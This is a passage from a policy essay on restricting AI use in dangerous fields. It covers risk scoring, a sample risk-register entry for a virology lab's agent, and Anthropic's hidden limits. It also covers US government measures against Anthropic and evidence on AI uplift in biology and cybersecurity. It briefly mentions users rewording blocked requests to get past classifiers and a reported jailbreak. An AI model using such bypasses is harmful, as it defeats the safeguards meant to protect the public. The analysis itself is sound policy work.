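The accident would score 2 × 2 = 4 with the toolkit's own likelihood bands, which narrowly restores the right order. More seriously, the toolkit's impact table has no row for deaths, while it rates any financial loss above £1 million as "catastrophic". A 60% chance of overspending by £1.2 million would therefore score 4 × 5 = 20, four times as much as a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths.

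Part of the problem is that the bands at the ends of the likelihood scale are very wide. According to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the government's national assessment has generally included events with at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the next year. The AI toolkit gives that chance the same score as a 4% chance, which is 4,000 times higher.

Multiplying the scores adds a further error. In the national register, each step up either scale means roughly five times as much, so the scores behave like logarithms, which should be added. If L is the likelihood score and I the impact score, expected deaths are roughly proportional to

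5^(L + I)

Adding the scores gives 6 for both the catastrophe and the accident. They tie because the catastrophe is far beyond the end of both scales. If the bands continued in the same steps, the catastrophe would score 0 for likelihood and 9 for impact, a total of 9. That is three steps above the accident, or 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as much, which is close to the true ratio of 100.

A risk matrix is a grid that turns ratings of likelihood and severity into a priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such a grid can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. He also found that matrices can be worse than choosing at random when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that rarer events are more severe. Restrictions on virology and power grids are mostly meant to prevent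 rare, severe events, so simple scoring is poorly suited to them.

A score also depends on the period assessed and on how risks are divided, neither of which changes the danger. The UK government assesses accidents over five years and deliberate attacks over two, because attackers' plans change faster. An accident with a 2% chance each year has about a 10% chance over five years and scores 4. An attack with the same annual chance has about a 4% chance over two years and scores 3. Splitting a risk can also lower its score: a 10% risk scores 4 on the national scale, but if a team divides it into five risks of 2%, each scores 3.

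The labels can mislead too. A "moderate" event in the national register may kill up to 200 people. The latest edition gives that rating to a cyberattack on water infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

Further analysis can also change a score. In 2023 the national register rated the impact of a water infrastructure failure as minor, the lowest of five levels. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates it as catastrophic, the highest level, because analysts had found much greater effects on essential services than they expected. A team that had used the 2023 score to decide how much control an AI agent could have over a waterworks would have needed to revisit that decision.

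### Better ways to compare risks

The simplest remedy is to record the estimated probability and the range of possible losses, and to use a score only as a label if a form requires one. The UK government adds a confidence rating to its national assessments and has outside experts challenge them. A team could also fully analyse every risk that could have a top-level impact, however low its score.

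A more thorough method is to divide the path to harm into steps and estimate each one. Ziosi and colleagues describe how nuclear engineers do this. A fault tree traces an accident back to its possible causes, and an event tree follows what might happen after a first failure. Researchers have begun to adapt such methods to AI, and one group has applied its version to nine cybersecurity risks. The PRA for AI project, which adapts probabilistic risk assessment, has produced a workbook that guides assessors through scenarios, severity, likelihood and how risks affect one another.

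Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory's agent has a 20% chance of drafting a dangerous experiment in a given year. Reviewers miss 10% of such drafts, 1% of the missed experiments produce a dangerous virus, and 1% of those viruses escape. The chance of an escape is

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000002

or 1 in 500,000. If the reviewers were tired and missed half of the drafts, it would rise to 1 in 100,000. The calculation shows how much each control contributes, which a single score does not. Its weakness is that the steps may be connected. A laboratory too short of staff to review plans carefully may also be careless with its waste, in which case the true chance is higher than the product suggests.

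### Who decides, who benefits and who bears the risk?

Even an accurate probability of harm leaves out who would suffer the harm and who chose to risk it. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) define an ethical risk of an AI system as the possibility that someone connected with it fails in a responsibility to someone else. Such a failure is a wrong, whether or not it is also a harm (a setback to someone's interests). A reckless driver who hits nobody may have wronged other people without harming them.

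For any risk, Douglas and colleagues ask who decides to take it, who benefits and who is exposed to it. When these are different people, some depend on others. They distinguish four such relationships, all of which can arise around a laboratory's AI agent:

| Relationship | Who decides | Who benefits | Who bears the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalist | A | B | B | A developer decides how its model works, and the scientists who use it gain or suffer from the results |
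| Guarantor | A | B | A | A developer promises to pay its customers' legal costs if the model's output breaches copyright, as Microsoft has done |
| Negative externality | A | A | B | A laboratory runs a risky experiment for its own benefit, and its neighbours could catch the virus |
| Adjudicatory | A | B | C | A safety committee decides whether the laboratory may expose the neighbours to that risk |

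The negative externality deserves the most suspicion, because people who gain from a risk without bearing it have less reason to be careful.

Dependence becomes domination when one side can impose risks on the other and no effective, publicly known rules limit that power. Douglas and colleagues use the example of self-driving taxis. Passengers choose to get in, but pedestrians on the same road never agreed to take part and can do little except campaign for a ban. A laboratory's staff are like the passengers, since they know about the virus and can work elsewhere, while its neighbours are like the pedestrians.

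A strict consent requirement would close every laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, because nobody can ask permission from everyone who might be infected. On Douglas and colleagues' account, public rules and a duty to answer to the people at risk can prevent domination without individual consent. This standard is workable, though it doesn't specify how strict the rules must be.

The same questions apply to the restriction itself. When Anthropic blocked most uses of Fable 5 in biology, the company made the decision, but much of the harm fell on the scientists who had to use a weaker model and on any patients who needed their results. A developer that turns a scientist away without giving a reason may have wronged her even if she finishes her work with another model. A team could record some of this under the toolkit's categories for fairness and redress, but it would then have to score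 each wrong from 1 to 5. A few sentences about the people affected are more informative than those scores.

### An entry for the virus laboratory

Suppose the laboratory that studies a respiratory virus has verified access to a model, so the developer no longer blocks the laboratory's virology questions. The laboratory must now set its own limits on the agent. Every detail of this entry is invented except the national estimate.

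| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The agent plans an experiment that makes a virus more dangerous, and nobody notices before staff carry it out. |
| Path to harm | A scientist asks how to study drug resistance. The agent plans an experiment that is likely to produce a resistant, more transmissible virus. The reviewer overlooks this, staff grow the virus, and an infected worker carries it outside. |
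| What is closed | For any virus that infects mammals or birds, the agent may not design changes to the virus, predict the effects of mutations that nobody has found in nature, or plan experiments that select for resistance, immune escape, easier spread or new hosts. |
| What stays open | Summaries of published papers, analysis of variants already found in patients, timetables, budgets, and drug tests on unmodified virus that last no more than three days. |
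| Evidence | In a 30-day trial, the agent drafted 40 plans. Two belonged in the closed area, and the scientist who had asked for them noticed only one. The UK government put the chance of a serious accidental release from laboratory work below 0.2% over five years, with limited impact. The laboratory found no data on releases involving an AI agent. |
| Likelihood without the limit | Three reviewers separately estimated the chance of a release caused by the agent's plans over the next year: 1 in 2,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. Confidence is low. |
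| Severity | From one infected worker to a pandemic. |
| Score | 1 × 5 = 5 on the AI toolkit's scales, for the university's form only. |
| People affected | The laboratory decides. The laboratory, its funder and future patients benefit from the research. Staff, their households and the public bear the risk. Staff commented on this entry, and two local residents sit on the safety committee. |
| Treatment and controls | Avoid the closed area and limit the rest. The agent has no ordering account and no access to laboratory machines. A classifier flags closed work, and a virologist from outside the project reads every plan. |
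| Alternatives considered | *No agent:* loses the safe uses too. *Approval by the scientist who asked:* missed one of two closed plans in the trial. *Removing only the agent's tools:* staff could still follow a dangerous plan by hand. *A model trained without virology:* worse at the permitted work, and uploaded papers would restore some of the knowledge. |
| Cost of restricting | Six hours of staff time a week and a three-week delay to the drug-resistance study. The cost to patients is unknown. |
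| Exemptions | The safety committee may open the closed area for one named project. In an outbreak, the safety officer may allow predictions about new mutations for 14 days and must tell the committee within 24 hours. |
| Dissent | *A virologist:* free software can make the same predictions, so the limit wastes time and prevents nothing. *The safety officer:* the agent should not see any unpublished virus data. |
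| Residual risk | Staff could plan closed work themselves or with another model. The classifier and the virologist could both miss a dangerous plan. The reviewers expect a lower likelihood but disagree on how much lower. The university's head of research has accepted this risk. |
| Owner | The head of the laboratory, by name. |
| Review | Every three months, and before any change of model or tools. |
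| Expiry | 4 June 2027. |
| Finding that would lift the limit | Outside virologists hide 60 closed plans among 240 harmless ones, and the classifier and the reviewing virologist together catch all 60. The committee would then let the agent draft closed plans, subject to the same review. |

Describing the closed area simply as "virology" would have stopped the agent from summarising a paper. The three-day limit on drug tests is somewhat arbitrary, but it is meant to separate short tests, which show whether a drug works, from long ones, which give resistant virus time to take over. A reviewer can check a number of days more easily than a scientist's intention.

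The trial is weak evidence because it covered only 40 plans. Two of them were closed, which is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 17%. The three reviewers' estimates of how likely a release is differ by a factor of 500, but all three score 1 for likelihood on the AI toolkit's scale, so someone who read only the score would not know that the reviewers disagreed.

The test for lifting the limit has a similar weakness. Even if the two checks caught all 60 hidden plans, they might still miss up to about 5% of such plans in practice. To show that they miss fewer than 1%, they would have to catch all of about 300 hidden plans. Experts would have to write these plans for dangerous experiments, and the laboratory would have to protect them. Sixty is a compromise, and the committee could reasonably ask for more before it opened the riskiest work.

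An expiry date also needs a rule for what happens if nobody acts by then. Automatic expiry would open the field by accident if a committee missed a meeting, while automatic renewal can make a temporary limit permanent. The laboratory could keep the area closed for 30 more days and require a written decision within that time. Without such a deadline, its scientists could face a long wait, like the US researchers whose projects stopped in 2025 and who waited about a year for new rules.

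The head of the laboratory owns the entry because she can change what the agent is allowed to do. But she also benefits from faster results, so someone else should accept the residual risk.

The virologist's objection is serious. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtered protein models are cheap to retrain on viruses, so a determined scientist could get similar help elsewhere. The laboratory should therefore count only the risk that its own agent adds. That added risk might still justify the limit, because the entry is mainly about staff who follow a dangerous plan without recognising it, and they would not look for another model.

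### Missing probabilities and disputed values

Recording the reviewers' estimates in a register does not make them more reliable. Testing the model would help only partly because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, tests measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. Where data are sparse, a team may have to rely on experts' estimates, but researchers have done little work on when to trust such estimates for the most capable AI systems.

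Whether the restriction is justified can depend on the missing number. Suppose that a release would kill 1,000 people on average, that the restriction would prevent it completely, and that slower drug research would cause 0.1 expected deaths a year. The restriction then saves lives on balance only if the yearly chance of a release without the restriction is above 1 in 10,000.

| Estimate | Chance of a release in a year | Expected deaths prevented | More than the cost of 0.1? |
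|---|---|---|---|
| Most worried reviewer | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Middle reviewer | 1 in 50,000 | 0.02 | No |
| Least worried reviewer | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | No |
| Ordinary average of the three | about 1 in 5,800 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Geometric average of the three | about 1 in 46,000 | 0.02 | No |

The ordinary average supports the restriction because the highest estimate dominates it. The geometric average, which multiplies the three estimates and takes the cube root, gives the extremes less influence and does not support the restriction. Both methods are reasonable, so the laboratory should choose one before it sees the estimates, or at least show both results.

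Slow harms are also hard to record as events with a probability. The UK government assesses AI as a "chronic" risk, which does its damage over years, separately from sudden emergencies. If young virologists stopped learning to design experiments because an agent did it for them, the harm would not occur on any particular day. The laboratory could still record it, but only by tracking something like how well its staff plan experiments without the agent.

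Better data would not settle every dispute either. Two people could agree on all the numbers and still disagree about whether a small chance of a pandemic should count for more than its expected deaths. They might also disagree about how to weigh patients who wait longer for a drug against neighbours who never agreed to the danger. The laboratory can use Douglas and colleagues' questions to identify the people to whom it owes an explanation, but not to decide how much risk it may impose on them. The head of research has to make that judgement, and she should record her reasons next to the objections of the colleagues she overruled.

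## Who decides, and who can challenge the decision?

A scientist who objects to a limit on her laboratory's agent can take it to a committee down the hall. Most people affected by a domain restriction have much less access to whoever imposed it. In 2026, Anthropic, the US government and two US courts all made decisions about what people could do with Anthropic's models, and the people affected had very different chances to object.

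### A limit that users could not see

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it restricted requests about biology, cybersecurity and building the most advanced language models. The last category included designing AI chips and setting up the systems that spread a model's training over many computers. A user who asked about biology was notified and got an answer from a weaker model. For AI development, Anthropic wrote in the system card that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but the programmer Willison (2026) quoted it at length on his blog.

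Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* quotes the methods the card listed. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity, or make small changes to its parameters. A researcher who asked why her training run kept failing might have followed poor advice for days and blamed her own code.

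Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic and every affected request came from them, the limit would apply to 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). If they were heavy users and sent 1% of all traffic, it would apply to 3%.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its safety concern was that it might speed up other developers who would build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it was uncertain how serious this risk was. It also had a commercial reason, since its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later cited national security, because Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve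 their chips. These reasons would justify different limits. The chip argument supports restricting certain countries, while the safety argument is about the pace of AI development, which Anthropic's own research also affects.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports objections from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it restricted for everyone else.

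Howard proposed the reverse, that the company with the strongest model should not use it to build more advanced AI and everyone else should be free to. This would remove the conflict of interest. It might not stop the most advanced AI from advancing, though he claimed it would, because a rival could use the model to build a better one.

On 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The company explained that a visible safeguard has to cover more requests to be robust, so it produces more false positives. This is probably because people who can see that a request was blocked can reword it until it gets through.

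Visible limits still seem better, because a user who sees a false positive can report it or switch to another model. Outsiders can also measure visible limits. The small test of Fable 5's biology classifier counted blocked questions, so it would not have detected a limit that let every question through but weakened the answers.

Anthropic did disclose the hidden limit, but in a 319-page document, and it did not tell users which answers the limit had made worse. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, accepts that Anthropic may keep competitors from using Fable 5 to build models, but calls hiding the limit a serious mistake. In a second post, Willison (2026) welcomed the change and argued that Anthropic should drop this category of refusals altogether.

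Protest worked quickly here, whereas biologists waited about two months for a narrower classifier. But the critics had influence that a small laboratory with one wrongly blocked request lacks, because they had large audiences and all objected to the same policy at once.

### The US measures of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive, issued under export control powers, that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls in this way.

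A rule meant to shut out foreigners also shut out Americans because Anthropic reportedly had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Business Report's *US tightens control over frontier AI models due to security concerns*.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood from conversations that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a report of the method and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

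Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own product, but Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, also said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order. The government may have had better evidence, but without stated reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the decision was sound.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, returned soon afterwards. This order makes some sense if officials mainly feared that members of the public would get around Fable 5's safeguards.

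Also on 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the Trump administration. There were about 20, which OpenAI did not name. The administration had requested the limit, not ordered it, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to its main rival. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and expected a wider release within weeks. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were deciding access company by company, with no law, process or oversight.

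A voluntary procedure has partly replaced such improvised measures. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June, the government can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. The details were still incomplete at the end of that month. The government also reviews individual customers' applications for Anthropic's highest tier of cyber access, which is far more precise than cutting off a whole model. However, the government still has the power behind the June directive, and a developer that declined to take part in the voluntary procedure might expect the government to use that power again.

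In its statement on the directive, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The hidden limit on AI research that Anthropic announced that same week would not have met its own standard of transparency.

### The contract dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms barred the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the department used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

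In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department.

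On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

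Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The department then issued formal designations under two statutes. The law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges under one statute go to an ordinary federal court and those under the other go directly to the appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

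The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. The department based its whole case on a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company cannot access or change a model once the department has installed it, and the government did not dispute this in court. Anthropic could have corrected the error in a letter if it had seen the memorandum beforehand.

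The Washington court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority considered it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon thought its contract allowed. This concern is stronger for future versions than for installed ones. But the California court had noted that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, which would leave time to ask Anthropic for an explanation.

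Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, while the California ruling blocks the wider measures against the company. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) calls a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. In August the government was expected to appeal against the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

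Both courts were independent of the two sides, but they had to decide whether the government had acted lawfully, not whether Claude is reliable enough to direct a weapon. Anthropic's contract could not keep other companies' AI from directing weapons, because it covered only Anthropic's models. Hegseth said that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

At the Washington hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department dissatisfied with Claude could decline to buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). The California court also accepted that the Pentagon may choose its supplier. This is a sensible starting point. A developer knows its model's weaknesses and can refuse to sell it for some purposes, and an elected government can use another supplier, but neither needs to punish the other for disagreeing.

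### Utah's staged opening

Utah chose to open prescribing to AI gradually. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a trial that began on 5 October, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment without a doctor's visit. The system may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

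The early stages can reveal common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If the physician finds no serious mistake in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%, or about 0.6% after 500 patients without one. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not occurring in the first 500.

The weekly sample is weaker still. Suppose that 1% of prescriptions contain a mistake and the physician checks 20 a week. Even if she recognises every mistake she sees, she has only an 18% chance of finding one in a given week.

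This schedule is probably acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes would be mild and a patient can stop using the cream. It would be reckless for an agent that designs viruses, because reviewing an experiment afterwards may be too late. The schedule should also depend on more than the number of patients. If the physician had to reject ten of the first 100 prescriptions, the system should not get more freedom at patient 101.

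Still, the company knew in advance how it would be supervised and when that supervision would change, while biologists who used Fable 5 had no such timetable.

### What a fair procedure needs

Douglas and colleagues' view that public rules can prevent domination is a useful starting point. The disputes of 2026 suggest what those rules should contain.

People affected by a restriction need to know about it before they can challenge it. If a safety classifier blocks or weakens an answer, this means telling the user each time. For a government order, it usually means warning the developer before the order takes effect.

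The California court gave freezing a suspected terrorist group's money as an example of an exception, because a warning would let the group move it. A jailbreak is different because the developer is the one who can repair the safeguard. Officials could tell the developer privately and keep the method from the public. If the danger is too urgent even for that, they should explain within days.

The reasons for a restriction have to be specific enough to answer. Engineers can check a claim that Anthropic can switch off an installed model, but a developer cannot correct a reason as vague as "national security". Some evidence may have to stay secret, but the California court held that the government must normally disclose the unclassified material and allow a written reply before it acts. The court cited earlier cases on terrorist groups and on companies labelled as Chinese military firms.

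Someone other than the original decision-maker must decide an appeal, and must do so quickly. Anthropic first asked Hegseth to reconsider his own designation, and he refused in June. By then it had also gone to court, within the 60 days the law allows (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The Washington court took 200 days to rule.

An order of 6 March gave the Department of War at most 180 days to remove Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That deadline fell on 2 September, about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic. Anthropic had asked the court to suspend the designation until it ruled. The judges refused in April because they did not want to manage the military's choice of AI during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC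 v. United States Department of War* recounts. Their reluctance is understandable, but an appeal offers little protection if it is decided after the restriction has taken full effect.

Courts are also far too slow for ordinary users, and even a fairly precise classifier produces too many false positives for any panel to hear every complaint. A developer could let users report a block with one click, have outside experts examine a sample of the reports, and change the rules when a pattern appears. Influential customers already get something like this. According to the California court, Claude refused some requests in 2025 from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A six-person laboratory without a federal agency's contacts should get the same attention.

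Access decisions need a similar safeguard, such as published criteria. In June, Axios reported that organisations had spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for access to its restricted Mythos model. Anthropic now has published criteria for cybersecurity, which at least let a rejected applicant argue that she meets them.

Independent review means someone with no stake in the result checks whether the restriction is justified. Anthropic had a commercial interest in limiting AI research by its competitors, and Hegseth was a party to the contract dispute he was deciding. Reviewers also need technical knowledge, or at least access to people who have it.

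Finally, a restriction should expire unless someone renews it with fresh reasons. This matters most in an emergency, when officials may have to act first and explain later. An emergency order could last 14 days and continue only if an outside reviewer had seen the evidence. Under that rule, the shutdown of Fable 5 would have needed a second justification at about the time the shutdown ended. Where the danger is catastrophic, a short extension like the one suggested for the virus laboratory would let the reviewer finish before the restriction expired.

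| | Anthropic's limit on AI research, as launched | US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Pentagon's designation of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | General notice in the system card, none to the affected user | To Anthropic, with no time to respond | Of the contract dispute, but not of the risk assessment |
| Reasons | Published, in general terms | No details in the letter | A memorandum that Anthropic first saw in court |
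| Appeal | Public protest | Talks with officials | To Hegseth, then to two courts |
| Independent review | None announced | None announced | By the courts, after the designation |
| Expiry | None announced | None announced | None |

Anthropic's change of 10 June fixed only the problem in the first row of its column in the table. Utah's pilot provides better notice and includes a plan to relax its restrictions, and the state examined the proposal before any patient took part. A patient who doubts her prescription would also need an easy way to reach a doctor, especially after the 500th patient, when most prescriptions no longer get a physician's review.

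### What the EU's public database adds

These safeguards mainly help people connected to the decision, such as a customer or a supplier. A public register can also inform outsiders. Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers will have to enter most Annex III systems in a public database before selling them, and public authorities will have to register their use of such systems. A rejected job applicant or a journalist could look up what a recruitment system is meant to do and who is responsible for it. Outsiders could also question a supplier's decision to register a system as not high-risk.

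The EU's database of high-risk AI systems has large gaps. Entries on police and migration systems will go into a non-public section. Suppliers will register AI for critical infrastructure at national level instead, so a water utility's customers may not find its AI agent in the EU database. The duty to register also takes effect only in December 2027, with the other delayed rules for Annex III of the AI Act.

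The database will list AI systems and their purposes, but not the questions that a general-purpose model refuses to answer. Anthropic's hidden limit would not have appeared in it, and a listing gives nobody a right of appeal. A similar register of restrictions could show which field a developer or government has restricted, since when and why, how to appeal, and when the restriction expires. Much of this could come from the organisation's own risk register. The public version would have to leave out some details, such as the wording that gets past a classifier, but a virologist could still learn from it that her field is restricted and whom to ask.

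## Is it right to close a field to AI?

A fair procedure can still end in a bad restriction, so the case for closing a field also has to hold up on its merits. For a field such as virology, that case rests on five premises:

1. Misuse or mistakes in the field could cause grave harm that is hard to reverse.
2. AI adds to the danger.
3. Developers can separate the field from others well enough to restrict it.
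4. Restricting one model lowers the danger even though other models exist.
5. The benefit is worth the cost.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. For example, someone may agree that a pandemic would be terrible and that AI could help start one, but oppose the restriction because a free model offers the same help.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The claim about grave harm is easiest to support in biology, because viruses copy themselves. A chemical leak stops growing when the tank is empty, but one infected traveller can carry a new virus to another continent, and nobody can recall it. Wrongly closing a field looks much easier to undo. Anthropic, for example, reopened everyday biology in Fable 5 about two months after closing it. Supporters of restriction therefore argue that a developer in doubt should close the field first and loosen the limit later.

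Restricting AI in a field can do permanent harm. If a patient dies while researchers wait for access to a model, changing the rules later doesn't help that patient. But the harm that restrictions are meant to prevent could be larger. A severe pandemic could kill millions of people within a year and overwhelm the hospitals that treat everyone else, whereas a delayed drug usually arrives eventually. That justifies some caution, but a developer shouldn't treat a restriction as harmless just because it can be lifted.

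Opponents can also object that a bad enough worst case would justify closing almost anything. Chemistry lessons cover explosives, and maps help people choose targets. Supporters can reply that closing a field requires a specific path from the model's help to the disaster, with some estimate of how likely each step is. Virology meets that requirement easily. Offensive cybersecurity meets it for attacks on hospitals or power grids, but less clearly for the theft of customer records.

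### How much AI helps with dangerous biology

AI adds to the danger only if it lets people do something they could not do with a search engine and a textbook. Researchers call this added ability "uplift" and have measured it mostly in beginners.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and had no human guidance. About half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5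 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that AI could have cut the completion rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group got further through almost every stage of the work. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the range around that estimate includes no effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

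In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the participants' notebooks and chat records to find another explanation for this result, which some people had taken as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. One task was to choose pieces of DNA from a list and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them finished the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and used those. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate among people who could have succeeded was 41%, not 21%.

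Bad advice from the models caused part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A trial with newer models might therefore find more uplift, although people with perfect advice might still spill, contaminate and mislabel things. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on such errors to prevent misuse, because the simplest path to it needs only basic laboratory skills.

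AI helps much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with only the internet had an accuracy of about 5%, compared with just over 17% for beginners with AI. The study describes the second group as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On one long virology task, AI made no clear difference, possibly because everyone received the key scientific paper. If so, much of AI's value to a beginner may lie in finding the right paper.

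Planning falls between these two kinds of work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A study for Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), was less alarming. It collected attack plans from 527 non-experts. Some wrote a plan with an unreleased model, some used only the internet, and some used the internet and then revised their plan with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

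The study counted uplift as material only if the model improved a score significantly, and by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only plans for radiological attacks, which spread radioactive material, met this standard. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. The standard is strict, so the study could have missed a smaller benefit in biology, and nobody carried out any of the plans. Still, a developer that had closed only biology, because of its reputation, would have left open the one field where the study found material uplift from this model.

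People with training may be a greater concern than beginners. When Anthropic asked biology experts to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards, the median rating was 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. The model gave overconfident plans and wrong quantities. Users who knew enough to challenge it were more likely to catch these errors, so a beginner would be more likely to follow them. There seems to be no published controlled trial of experts using AI in a physical laboratory, which is a serious gap because experts need the least help to become dangerous.

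The measurements so far support a narrower claim than many experts make. AI clearly helps with finding, designing and planning, and it probably helps trained people most, but the evidence that it enables a beginner to make a virus is weak. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within three years. Those experts may well be right about newer models.

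A model can help an attacker get much further in offensive cybersecurity than in fields that require laboratory work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2025 models began to complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. Few people now dispute that AI adds to the danger in this field.

### Drawing the line around a field

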